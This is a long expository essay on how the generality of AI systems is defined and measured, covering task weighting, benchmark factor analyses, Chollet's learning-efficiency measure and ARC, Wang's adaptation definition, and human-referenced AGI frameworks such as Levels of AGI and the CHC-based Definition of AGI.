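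The theory divides the variance in scores by source. Some comes from differences between systems in their universe scores, and some from particular systems doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks. If these two parts are 0.02 and 0.06, the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects differences in universe scores is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06/n), where n is the number of tasks. With 3 tasks the share is 50%, and it takes 27 tasks to reach 90%. Adding tasks from the same universe improves the estimate of systems' scores in that universe, but the result still isn't an estimate of their scores in another one.

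Item response theory and generalizability theory conflict less than they seem to. If one ability explained performance on every task, systems would rank the same in every reasonable universe of tasks, and specifying a universe would be a formality. How much the choice of universe matters therefore depends partly on how unevenly systems perform across tasks, which is an empirical question.

### Generality as the shape of a curve

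In 2021 a group around the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo tried to measure the generality of an individual system without comparing it with others. This is the work that Dhar and colleagues built on, and it uses the same curve of success rates by difficulty. The area under the curve is the system's capability, C. If H is the average difficulty of the items that the system solves, then

spread = √(C × (2H − C)),

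and generality is 1 divided by the spread.

A system that solves half the items at every level up to difficulty 2 has a generality of only 1. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond has a spread of zero, and so infinite generality, whether it stops at difficulty 1 or at difficulty 10. Unlike Dhar and colleagues' formula, the original measure doesn't penalise ability. A simple assistant can therefore be fully general while a highly capable specialist has low generality.

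The method requires a measure of difficulty for every task. One option is to count how many people or systems fail the task, but the result then depends on which ones are tested. Another is to use features of the task itself, such as its size, its noise, or the memory or number of steps a solution needs. This avoids relying on a reference population, but somebody has to decide what counts as a step, much as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference computer.

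The choice can reverse a conclusion. If each of the three tasks from the opening section takes up one unit of difficulty, the results for X and Y are as follows.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, in either order | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Generality if coding is easiest and physical planning hardest | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Generality if physical planning is easiest and coding hardest | 0.54 | 0.68 |

An evaluator who judged difficulty by where language models fail might well rank coding first and call X more general, while one who judged it by where ordinary people fail would probably rank physical planning first and choose Y.

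### Eighteen scales of demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), with Hernández-Orallo as corresponding author, make a more ambitious attempt to define difficulty independently of any population. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* replaces the single difficulty scale with 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. A question with ten simple sums, for example, is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic.

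A written rubric describes each level from 0 to 5 and above. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. They applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings. *Scales++* (2025) says that GPT-4o did the rating. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 language models tested, although Zhou and colleagues checked that its ratings agreed with people's.

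A tested system gets a curve and an ability score for each scale, and the scores don't depend on how other systems did. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item's demand on the second scale exceeds the system's ability.

The method seems to work reasonably well for prediction. The ADeLe Team, who developed the scales, report results for a predictor trained on the ratings to tell which items a language model would get right. Given one item that the model solved and one that it failed, the predictor gave the solved item the better chance in 73% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing. These items came from tasks that the predictor had not trained on, and it did only slightly better on familiar tasks.

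The scales also make the worst-case criterion more practical. Requiring at least level 3 on each of the 18 scales is a definite standard that needs no weights, but it depends on which scales are included and treats level 3 for attention as equal to level 3 for natural science. Zhou and colleagues chose the scales with language models in mind and left out abilities such as auditory processing. A list for robots would have to be longer, and X might fail on one of the added scales.

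### Whether AI results hang together

Several groups have looked for a general factor in AI results, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early studies that disagreed. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac then found a factor that contributed to every benchmark, along with a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. According to Krakauer, their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence, because they found little sign of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

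The largest later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), applies a version of the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of starting with factor analysis. It gives each AI model one number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how steeply scores rise with capability. The data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but include only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The method is partly meant to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

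Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture what a model can do, but they wanted to see how well the simplest approach would work. Its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The capability numbers also correlated with an independent measure based on how long people take to do the software tasks that a model can complete.

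The prediction errors differed by company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies have different priorities.

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*), and its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *FAQ*). A model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). The calculation solves for both at once, so this isn't a vicious circle. But because difficulty depends on how models perform, a test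 that any child could pass would count as very difficult if today's models all failed it.

Three studies from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used published scores for 156 language models and found that one factor was enough. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found one large factor and two smaller ones that exceeded what random data would produce, and used all three for its predictions. Krakauer collected results for 39 models, 19 of which had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Greg Burnham, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a noticeably weaker factor in the data behind the index.

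| Study | What it analysed | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A collection of results called WILD | Almost 70% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
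| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 or later, models with at least 8 scores | About 50% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and handled missing scores differently. Still, every study in the table found a factor at least as strong as the one usually found in people. X is excellent at coding and poor at physical planning, which would make it unusual in these samples, although no benchmark in Krakauer's main set would have revealed its weakness.

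### Why the scores rise together

The simplest objection is that newer and larger models are better at everything, so any sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI raised this concern about its own finding, a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Some of its benchmarks include scores for both GPT-2 XL (2019) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

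Krakauer tested this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The average correlation between his five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but all ten correlations stayed positive. The main factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. He also compared models released closer together, and the factor explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Progress over time therefore accounts for only part of the factor's strength.

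Krakauer takes the drop from 92% to 77% as a sign that companies had begun to specialise. Each group had only seven models, so the evidence is suggestive at most. His figure for the following period, 64% on a slightly smaller set of benchmarks, comes from four models, and he accepts that it can't support a statistical test.

He also argues that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is removed, since seven of the ten correlations then turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But most of this pattern follows from how the factor is built. It weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the remainders vary about equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The grouping he found is more informative,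 because competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short coding problems.

Controlling for release date doesn't remove the effect of model size, since companies often release a small and a large model on the same day. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Size might be what produces a general ability, so this correlation isn't really an argument against one. It would count more against a general ability if size helped only on the kinds of task that the training data covered.

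Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers look at. Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported and on benchmarks that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they measured and small enough to be due to chance. The result is mildly reassuring, but the comparison used only about ten benchmarks of each kind. It also can't detect the effect of training heavily on mathematics and code in general, which would raise scores on both kinds.

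The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Imagine nine mathematics benchmarks that rank every model in the same order, and one test of warehouse work that is unrelated to them. The main factor would explain 90% of the variance, the same as in Krakauer's data, but would not predict performance on warehouse work. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the estimated rate of progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the result, but removing benchmarks can't show how adding a new kind of task would change it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful work.

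They also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Physical planning gained weight in the same way when the opening section split it into three tasks. They suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks that matter to them. A single capability number can therefore still contain a task distribution, although the weights matter less when the benchmarks agree.

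The ADeLe Team add an objection to any method based on differences between systems. If every model in a sample has some ability, or every model lacks it, the ability causes no differences and no factor will reflect it. For instance, if all the systems in a study scored 0.2 on physical planning, deleting that task would leave the factor unchanged. The ADeLe Team argue that human factor studies suffer less from this because human abilities are fairly stable over time and psychologists spent decades making their tests diverse, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months.

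In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Early language models seemed to fit the deep world, because learning to predict web text made them good at many language tasks that had previously needed specialised programs. AlphaGo seemed to fit the contingent world, because it was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

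Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because of a second, weaker factor in the data. Models that score high on it are good at using computers and working through long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so he calls the factor "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. The factor is only borderline significant, and Burnham doesn't consider it strong evidence. He gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data, which they would need less of if every improvement carried over to everything else.

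If the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability, evaluators could disagree about the task distribution and still rank systems in nearly the same order, as Spearman expected. If the factor is contingent, it covers the tasks that developers chose to pay for, and a different set of customers would have produced a different factor. Burnham suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual skill that models have not trained on correlate with scores on other benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual.

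## Defining general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns

If outsiders don't know what a model trained on, they can't tell whether a high score reflects an ability to learn or a lot of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that any test of skill alone has this problem. Developers who know a task in advance can raise the score by building in knowledge or adding training data, without necessarily making the system better at anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

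On this view, a system's generality depends on what it can learn, regardless of its current skills. Chollet, whose 2017 essay denied that general intelligence exists, doesn't claim to offer a definition that is independent of a list of tasks, although this view might seem to provide one.

### The parts of Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. When an algorithm trains a network to play a game, the algorithm is the "intelligent system" and the network is a "skill program". After training, an evaluator tests the program in new situations, such as unseen levels. Skill is the average score the program would get if the evaluator repeated this endlessly.

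Three other quantities describe how the system reached that result, each measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

- Priors are the share of that program that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that reaches the system in training and is new to it. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from ten rounds and a slow one needs a hundred, the slow one has had more experience, because information that it failed to absorb still counts as new when it arrives again.
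- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after one takes into account the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Chollet's text calls it the share that these two "explain", but his formula gives the share that they leave out.

Chollet illustrates the difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but it fails if a new point at −0.1 is "true". A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right, though the program is longer. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, reward an agent for continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. In Chollet's scheme, a task on which the simplest rule keeps working has no generalisation difficulty and adds nothing to the score.

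The full measure is

*I* = Avg [ω × θ × Σ *p* × GD/(*P* + *E*)],

where the average runs over the tasks in a chosen scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of reaching that level. The inner sum runs over the training histories that end in success, each with its probability *p*, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets about half the credit. GD is the generalisation difficulty, *P* the priors and *E* the experience.

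The formula doesn't include computing power, time or energy, which Chollet lists as other kinds of efficiency that one could add. Two learners that got the same skill from the same information would score the same, even if one used a million times as much electricity.

### Equal skill, unequal experience

Suppose the shortest good solution to a coding task is 100 bits long, and systems V and W end up equally good at the task. Both start with 20 bits of the solution and have a generalisation difficulty of 50 bits, or 0.5 as a fraction of the solution's length. V needs 80 bits of experience, while W needs 180 because it absorbs information more slowly. The value and required skill are the same for both, so we can leave them out. V scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, and W scores 0.5/(0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25.

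A test of skill would rate the two systems equal, but by Chollet's measure V is twice as intelligent on this task. A third system, whose developers built in the whole solution, would also solve the task but would score zero, because it doesn't need to generalise.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, these scores depend on the language the programs are written in. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that the invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can alter each program's length, but not how much it can alter a ratio of lengths. If one language makes every program a million bits longer than another does, a difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. The same switch also greatly changes the three systems' scores.

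| | Prior bits | Bits of experience | Bits left to generalise | Score | Score in the longer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 80 | 50 | 0.5 | 10,000.5 |
| W | 20 | 180 | 50 | 0.25 | 5,000.25 |
| Built-in solution | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the longer language, the system that learned nothing scores almost as high as V and twice as high as W, which defeats the purpose of the measure.

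Gurevich accepts that one could fix a language with little built-in information. He adds that no program can even approximate these lengths to within a fixed error. But he doubts that the formalism matters much to Chollet's approach. That seems right, because one can often compare two learners well enough by counting the examples or hours of practice each needed.

### Where the task weights enter

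The scope and the values ω play the same role as the task family and the task distribution in the opening section. Chollet acknowledges that "all intelligence is relative to a scope of application" and calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".

Suppose the scope also includes physical planning, and V and W again reach the same skill. V learns more slowly here: its priors and experience add up to 4, compared with 2 for W. With a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, V scores 0.125 on physical planning and W scores 0.25. If coding and physical planning have equal value, V leads overall by 0.31 to 0.25. If physical planning is worth four times as much as coding, W leads by 0.25 to 0.20. The two systems tie when physical planning is worth twice as much. A weighted mean of skill would be a tie under any weights, because V and W have the same skill on each task. Measuring efficiency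 can distinguish them, but which one scores higher depends on the weights.

Chollet allows the scope to contain infinitely many tasks. If it does, the average must weight tasks unequally even when they all have the same value, just as Legg and Hutter's measure must weight environments unequally.

He also defines each system's scope as all the valuable tasks it can learn. Averaging over that scope would reward narrowness, because a system that learned coding as efficiently as V and could learn nothing else would score 0.5, above V's 0.31. Chollet avoids this by recommending that systems be compared only over a shared scope, at a skill level they can all reach. Somebody has to choose that scope, and a system that can't learn one of the tasks drops out of the comparison.

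Chollet chooses the tasks that people can do, though he doesn't claim that people are general in an absolute sense. People can look at a few points on a map and find a route through them that is close to the shortest possible, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet uses the human scope anyway because he thinks it is the only one we can meaningfully assess at present.

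### Core knowledge and the ARC tests

A fair comparison between people and machines should also assume the same priors for both. Chollet takes his list of priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions people are born with. The list has four parts: the world contains objects that hold together and persist, some objects are agents with goals, small quantities can be compared and added, and space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

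The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of 1,000 puzzles meant to require nothing beyond this list. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it rebounds off an obstacle. The solver has three attempts to produce the exact output for a new grid. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

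Core Knowledge limits the task family but doesn't determine the weights. The score is the share of evaluation puzzles a system solves, so every puzzle counts equally, and the weight of symmetry or counting depends on how many puzzles of each kind people happened to write. The score is therefore the weighted mean from the opening section, with the puzzle writers' choices as the task distribution.

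The score also leaves out most of the formula. It doesn't measure generalisation difficulty, and the small number of examples limits a system's experience within a puzzle but not what it learned beforehand. Chollet writes that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, which would seem to exclude language models trained on much of the internet. In 2019 he knew of no machine-learning method that could make headway on ARC, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. This is good evidence that the model can solve such puzzles, but the score by itself can't show how efficiently it learned to solve them.

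Chollet suggested a format closer to his definition. The solver would keep requesting new cases and getting feedback until it was reliably right, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed.

ARC excludes language, learned symbols such as arrows, knowledge of real objects, quantities above about ten, and events that unfold over time. Chollet deliberately left out language and learned symbols because including them would reward knowledge. But learning a language or a trade also involves acquiring skill, and a system could be quick at grid puzzles but slow to learn a language or a trade. He acknowledged that nobody had established whether ARC results predict success at anything else, and that the list of innate human knowledge is still uncertain. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, considers ARC too problem-specific for his own system because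 it is entirely visual.

### A definition that names no tasks

Pei Wang's definition of intelligence comes closest to doing without tasks. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", with no task family, weights or scoring rule. *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020) describes the article as an argument for both this definition and Wang's research project, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Rapaport (2020) objects in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that Wang has defined intelligence but not AI, though intelligence is the part that matters here.

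Wang wanted a definition with a sharp boundary, and his excludes some systems without referring to particular tasks. A program that returns to the same state after every run always treats the same input the same way. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't intelligent by this definition, however hard the problems it solves.

The word "insufficient" implicitly refers to tasks, because knowledge can only be insufficient for something. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) point out in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a bee navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of its own movements. It rarely if ever lacks what it needs to find its way, but it would lack almost everything it needed to play chess. Wang, whom Crosby and Shevlin quote, answers that insufficiency describes a system's overall situation and not every task. That is reasonable, but the overall situation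 still depends on which tasks may come up.

Crosby and Shevlin use the bee to introduce the "Resilient Expert", a system with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely faces uncertainty. They also describe a "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. Both seem intelligent, but neither fits Wang's definition easily. A nematode worm also copes well with its surroundings, but its goals are simple and its environment is stable. To distinguish the worm from the Resilient Expert, Crosby and Shevlin would put more emphasis on how complex a system's tasks are and how well it solves them. This would bring the definition closer to ordinary usage, but someone would have to judge which tasks are complex.

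Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, considers Wang's definition the most important so far, but finds "adaptation" too broad because sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt through evolution, neither of which involves thought. He would add that the agent or someone else must be able to constrain the adaptation at will, for example by requiring the agent to do the dishes before noon or without breaking them. The amended definition still doesn't list any tasks, but a system may handle some constraints better than others, so comparing two systems requires choosing which constraints to test.

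In a 2022 paper, Wang writes *S*(*t*) for a system's problem-solving ability at time *t* and *S*′(*t*) for the rate at which it changes. *S* measures skill, and *S*′ is closer to intelligence. In a fixed program *S*′ is zero, in ordinary machine learning it falls towards zero as training ends, and in an adaptive system such as NARS it should stay roughly constant. Wang thinks people confuse skill with intelligence because humans start life with similar abilities, so the ones who end up more skilled have usually learned faster. Computer systems have no common starting point, so a high score may come entirely from what the developers built in.

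But calculating *S*′ requires *S*, which comes from performance on particular problems. Which system learns faster also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one system improves from 50% to 60% correct in a month, while another improves from 90% to 98%. The first gained more percentage points, but the second eliminated four fifths of its errors, compared with one fifth for the first.

Wang accepts most of this. He writes that the choice of test problems "will inevitably introduce bias", and that even among versions of NARS, some pairs can't be ranked. His proposed "IQ" for a machine is the percentage of comparable systems that it outranks, so it depends on the comparison group. He also thinks that systems built on very different ideas of intelligence shouldn't be compared. His definition can therefore separate adaptive systems from non-adaptive ones without a task distribution, but it can't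 always rank two adaptive systems by intelligence.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also favour the ability to learn over existing skill, but they want to stop calling that ability general. Yann LeCun is one of the four authors, and the paper develops the position he took in his exchange with Demis Hassabis.

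Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They then ask whether each definition is feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. They also consider Chollet's definition inconsistent because it calls human abilities general, and OpenAI's impossible to assess because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

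Their case that humans are not general relies partly on LeCun's chess example and partly on abilities such as echolocation that some animals have and people lack. In reply to Hassabis's argument about Turing machines, they write that finite memory, time and attention restrict people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". If all problems are weighted equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, this is true of people and of any finite machine. But humans cover much more than a sliver if the weights reflect the tasks people care about. The claim that humans are not general therefore also depends on a task distribution.

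Another argument is that finite energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. But a learner can wait until a task comes up before preparing for it. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. They make an exception for a system that directs each task to the right specialised part. This exception is large, because such a system could perform very well across many tasks.

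In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. They describe it as most similar to Chollet's definition, except that they reject the word "general" and his use of human performance as the benchmark.

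Dropping the word avoids the charge of inconsistency, but their other two tests still raise problems. Taken literally, the definition isn't feasible, because nobody can exceed a person who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Changing the wording to "match or exceed" would fix this. A summary elsewhere in the paper requires only "anything important that we can do", which covers fewer tasks than "any task".

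Assessment is harder. Suppose V and W both learn to surpass people at coding and physical planning, and the two tasks count equally.

| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed for coding | 10 | 100 |
| Hours needed for physical planning | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average time per task | 505 hours | 100 hours |
| Average speed, in tasks per 100 hours | 5.05 | 1 |

W is about five times as fast as V when compared by average time, but V is about five times as fast as W when compared by average speed. Measuring "speed of adaptation" therefore requires a rule for combining results across tasks, as well as a weight for each task. V has the shorter average time once coding makes up more than about 91% of the total weight. The result also depends on prior training, since a system already trained on similar tasks would adapt sooner. Chollet's formula would count that training against the system, but a measure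 of speed alone would not.

One could avoid the weights by requiring a system to learn every task in the family within a fixed time. With a limit of 200 hours, W would pass and V would fail. This is the worst-case criterion applied to learning time instead of the score, and it still needs a task family.

For tasks outside the human range, the family depends on which ones have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined this precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possibilities, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. That may be true of their case for specialisation, but the choice does affect whether a particular system counts as SAI. A system that could quickly learn to design profitable advertisements but not to decode whale song might qualify if utility meant economic value, and fail if it were decided by societal agreement.

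The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* contrasts the paper with objections from Hassabis and Elon Musk. Both men were replying to LeCun's earlier remarks in December 2025, so their objections are about whether humans are general, not about SAI.

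## Letting human abilities or human work fix the tasks

Chollet measured learning over the tasks that people can do because he thought no other scope could be meaningfully assessed at present. Other definitions of AGI make people the standard outright. Someone who holds such a definition can accept the relational view that generality depends on a set of tasks and see no problem in it, because human abilities or human work already supply the set. This has some appeal, since most people who ask whether a machine is generally intelligent want to know how it compares with a person.

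A definition of general intelligence can take its tasks from human abilities or human work. Psychologists have long lists of what the human mind can do, and a machine could count as general if it matched people on those abilities. It could instead count as general if it did most of the work that people are paid to do. Either way, the definition must still weight the tasks unless it requires the machine to pass all of them.

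### Ranking machines against people

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which grades a system by comparing its performance with people's. It grades narrow and general systems separately, on six levels: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a virtuoso system reaches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. Deep Blue counts as a virtuoso narrow system. Scientific American explains that ChatGPT and Gemini counted as "emerging AGI" because they equalled or slightly beat an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

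Percentiles put unlike tasks on a common scale, so an evaluator can compare a result in chess with one in translation, but they don't show how much weight each result should get. They also depend on the comparison group, since a program that beats 99% of adults at chess might beat only half of the people who play regularly. Morris and her colleagues did not say how to establish human skill levels, and Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks for the comparison was still "an active area of research".

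*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind and co-written by Shane Legg, specifies much of what the levels left open. It divides the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

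An evaluator would test a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system beats. The profile has no total score, so nobody has to decide how to weight attention against memory.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This understates how demanding the standard is, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is. If the faculties are unrelated, it is one in 1,024. The standard applies the worst-case criterion to faculties instead of tasks.

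The framework also depends on task weights within each faculty. Ranking systems on memory requires a single memory score for each, and the simplest method that Burnell and colleagues suggest is to combine a system's results on the memory tasks. If nine of those tasks use text and one uses pictures, a system that remembers only text will score much higher than it would if the split were even. The framework has not yet produced an assessment of any system, partly because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

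### Ten abilities at a tenth each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) score real systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define an AGI as a system with at least the range and level of mental ability of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which is based on a century of factor analysis of human test results. The model has three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom.

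Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities to machines and weight each at 10% to reward breadth. Each cell in the table shows how many of the ten available points a model earned.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
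| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what happened recently | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
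| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which the tests check with requests such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Newer models have since replaced both models, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition gives scores only for these two.

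The CHC model supplies the list of abilities but not the weights. Factor analysis shows which tests tend to rank people in the same order, not whether mathematics matters as much as hearing. The abilities at the next level down also need weights. Planning, rhythm and musical judgement are worth one point each, while recognising speech is worth four. Avoiding false statements is also worth four points, and neither model earned any of them. A law firm might want this kind of accuracy to count for much more.

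The total changes a good deal under other defensible weights. The first row below is the published score, and the other rows apply different weights to the same results.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 10% each | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning at 20% each; the other six share 20% | 39% | 79% |
| The three memory abilities at 20% each; the other seven share 40% | 24% | 44% |
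| Long-term memory as one ability, making nine with equal weights | 28% | 61% |
| Six physical and sensory abilities added, with a score of zero on each | 17% | 36% |

An employer who needs help with documents could say GPT-5 was about four fifths of the way to AGI, while someone who wants an assistant that remembers them could say it was less than halfway.

The last two rows change the list of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the definition's ten abilities to 16 broad ones in a review by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also coauthored the definition. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two. By the paper's count, they also leave out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. They explain that they want to measure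 the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. That is reasonable, but psychologists do count the omitted abilities among human abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also draws on CHC theory, gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. Applying that split to GPT-5's 57%, with zero for the physical half, would give about 29%.

The two frameworks with ten parts don't agree with each other either. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, while Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues give sight and hearing 20% of the score, while Burnell and colleagues put both in a single faculty. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a whole faculty, but its nearest equivalent in *A Definition of AGI*, understanding other people's mental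 states, is worth two points out of 100. Both groups started from research on the human mind, which evidently doesn't determine how to divide the mind into parts.

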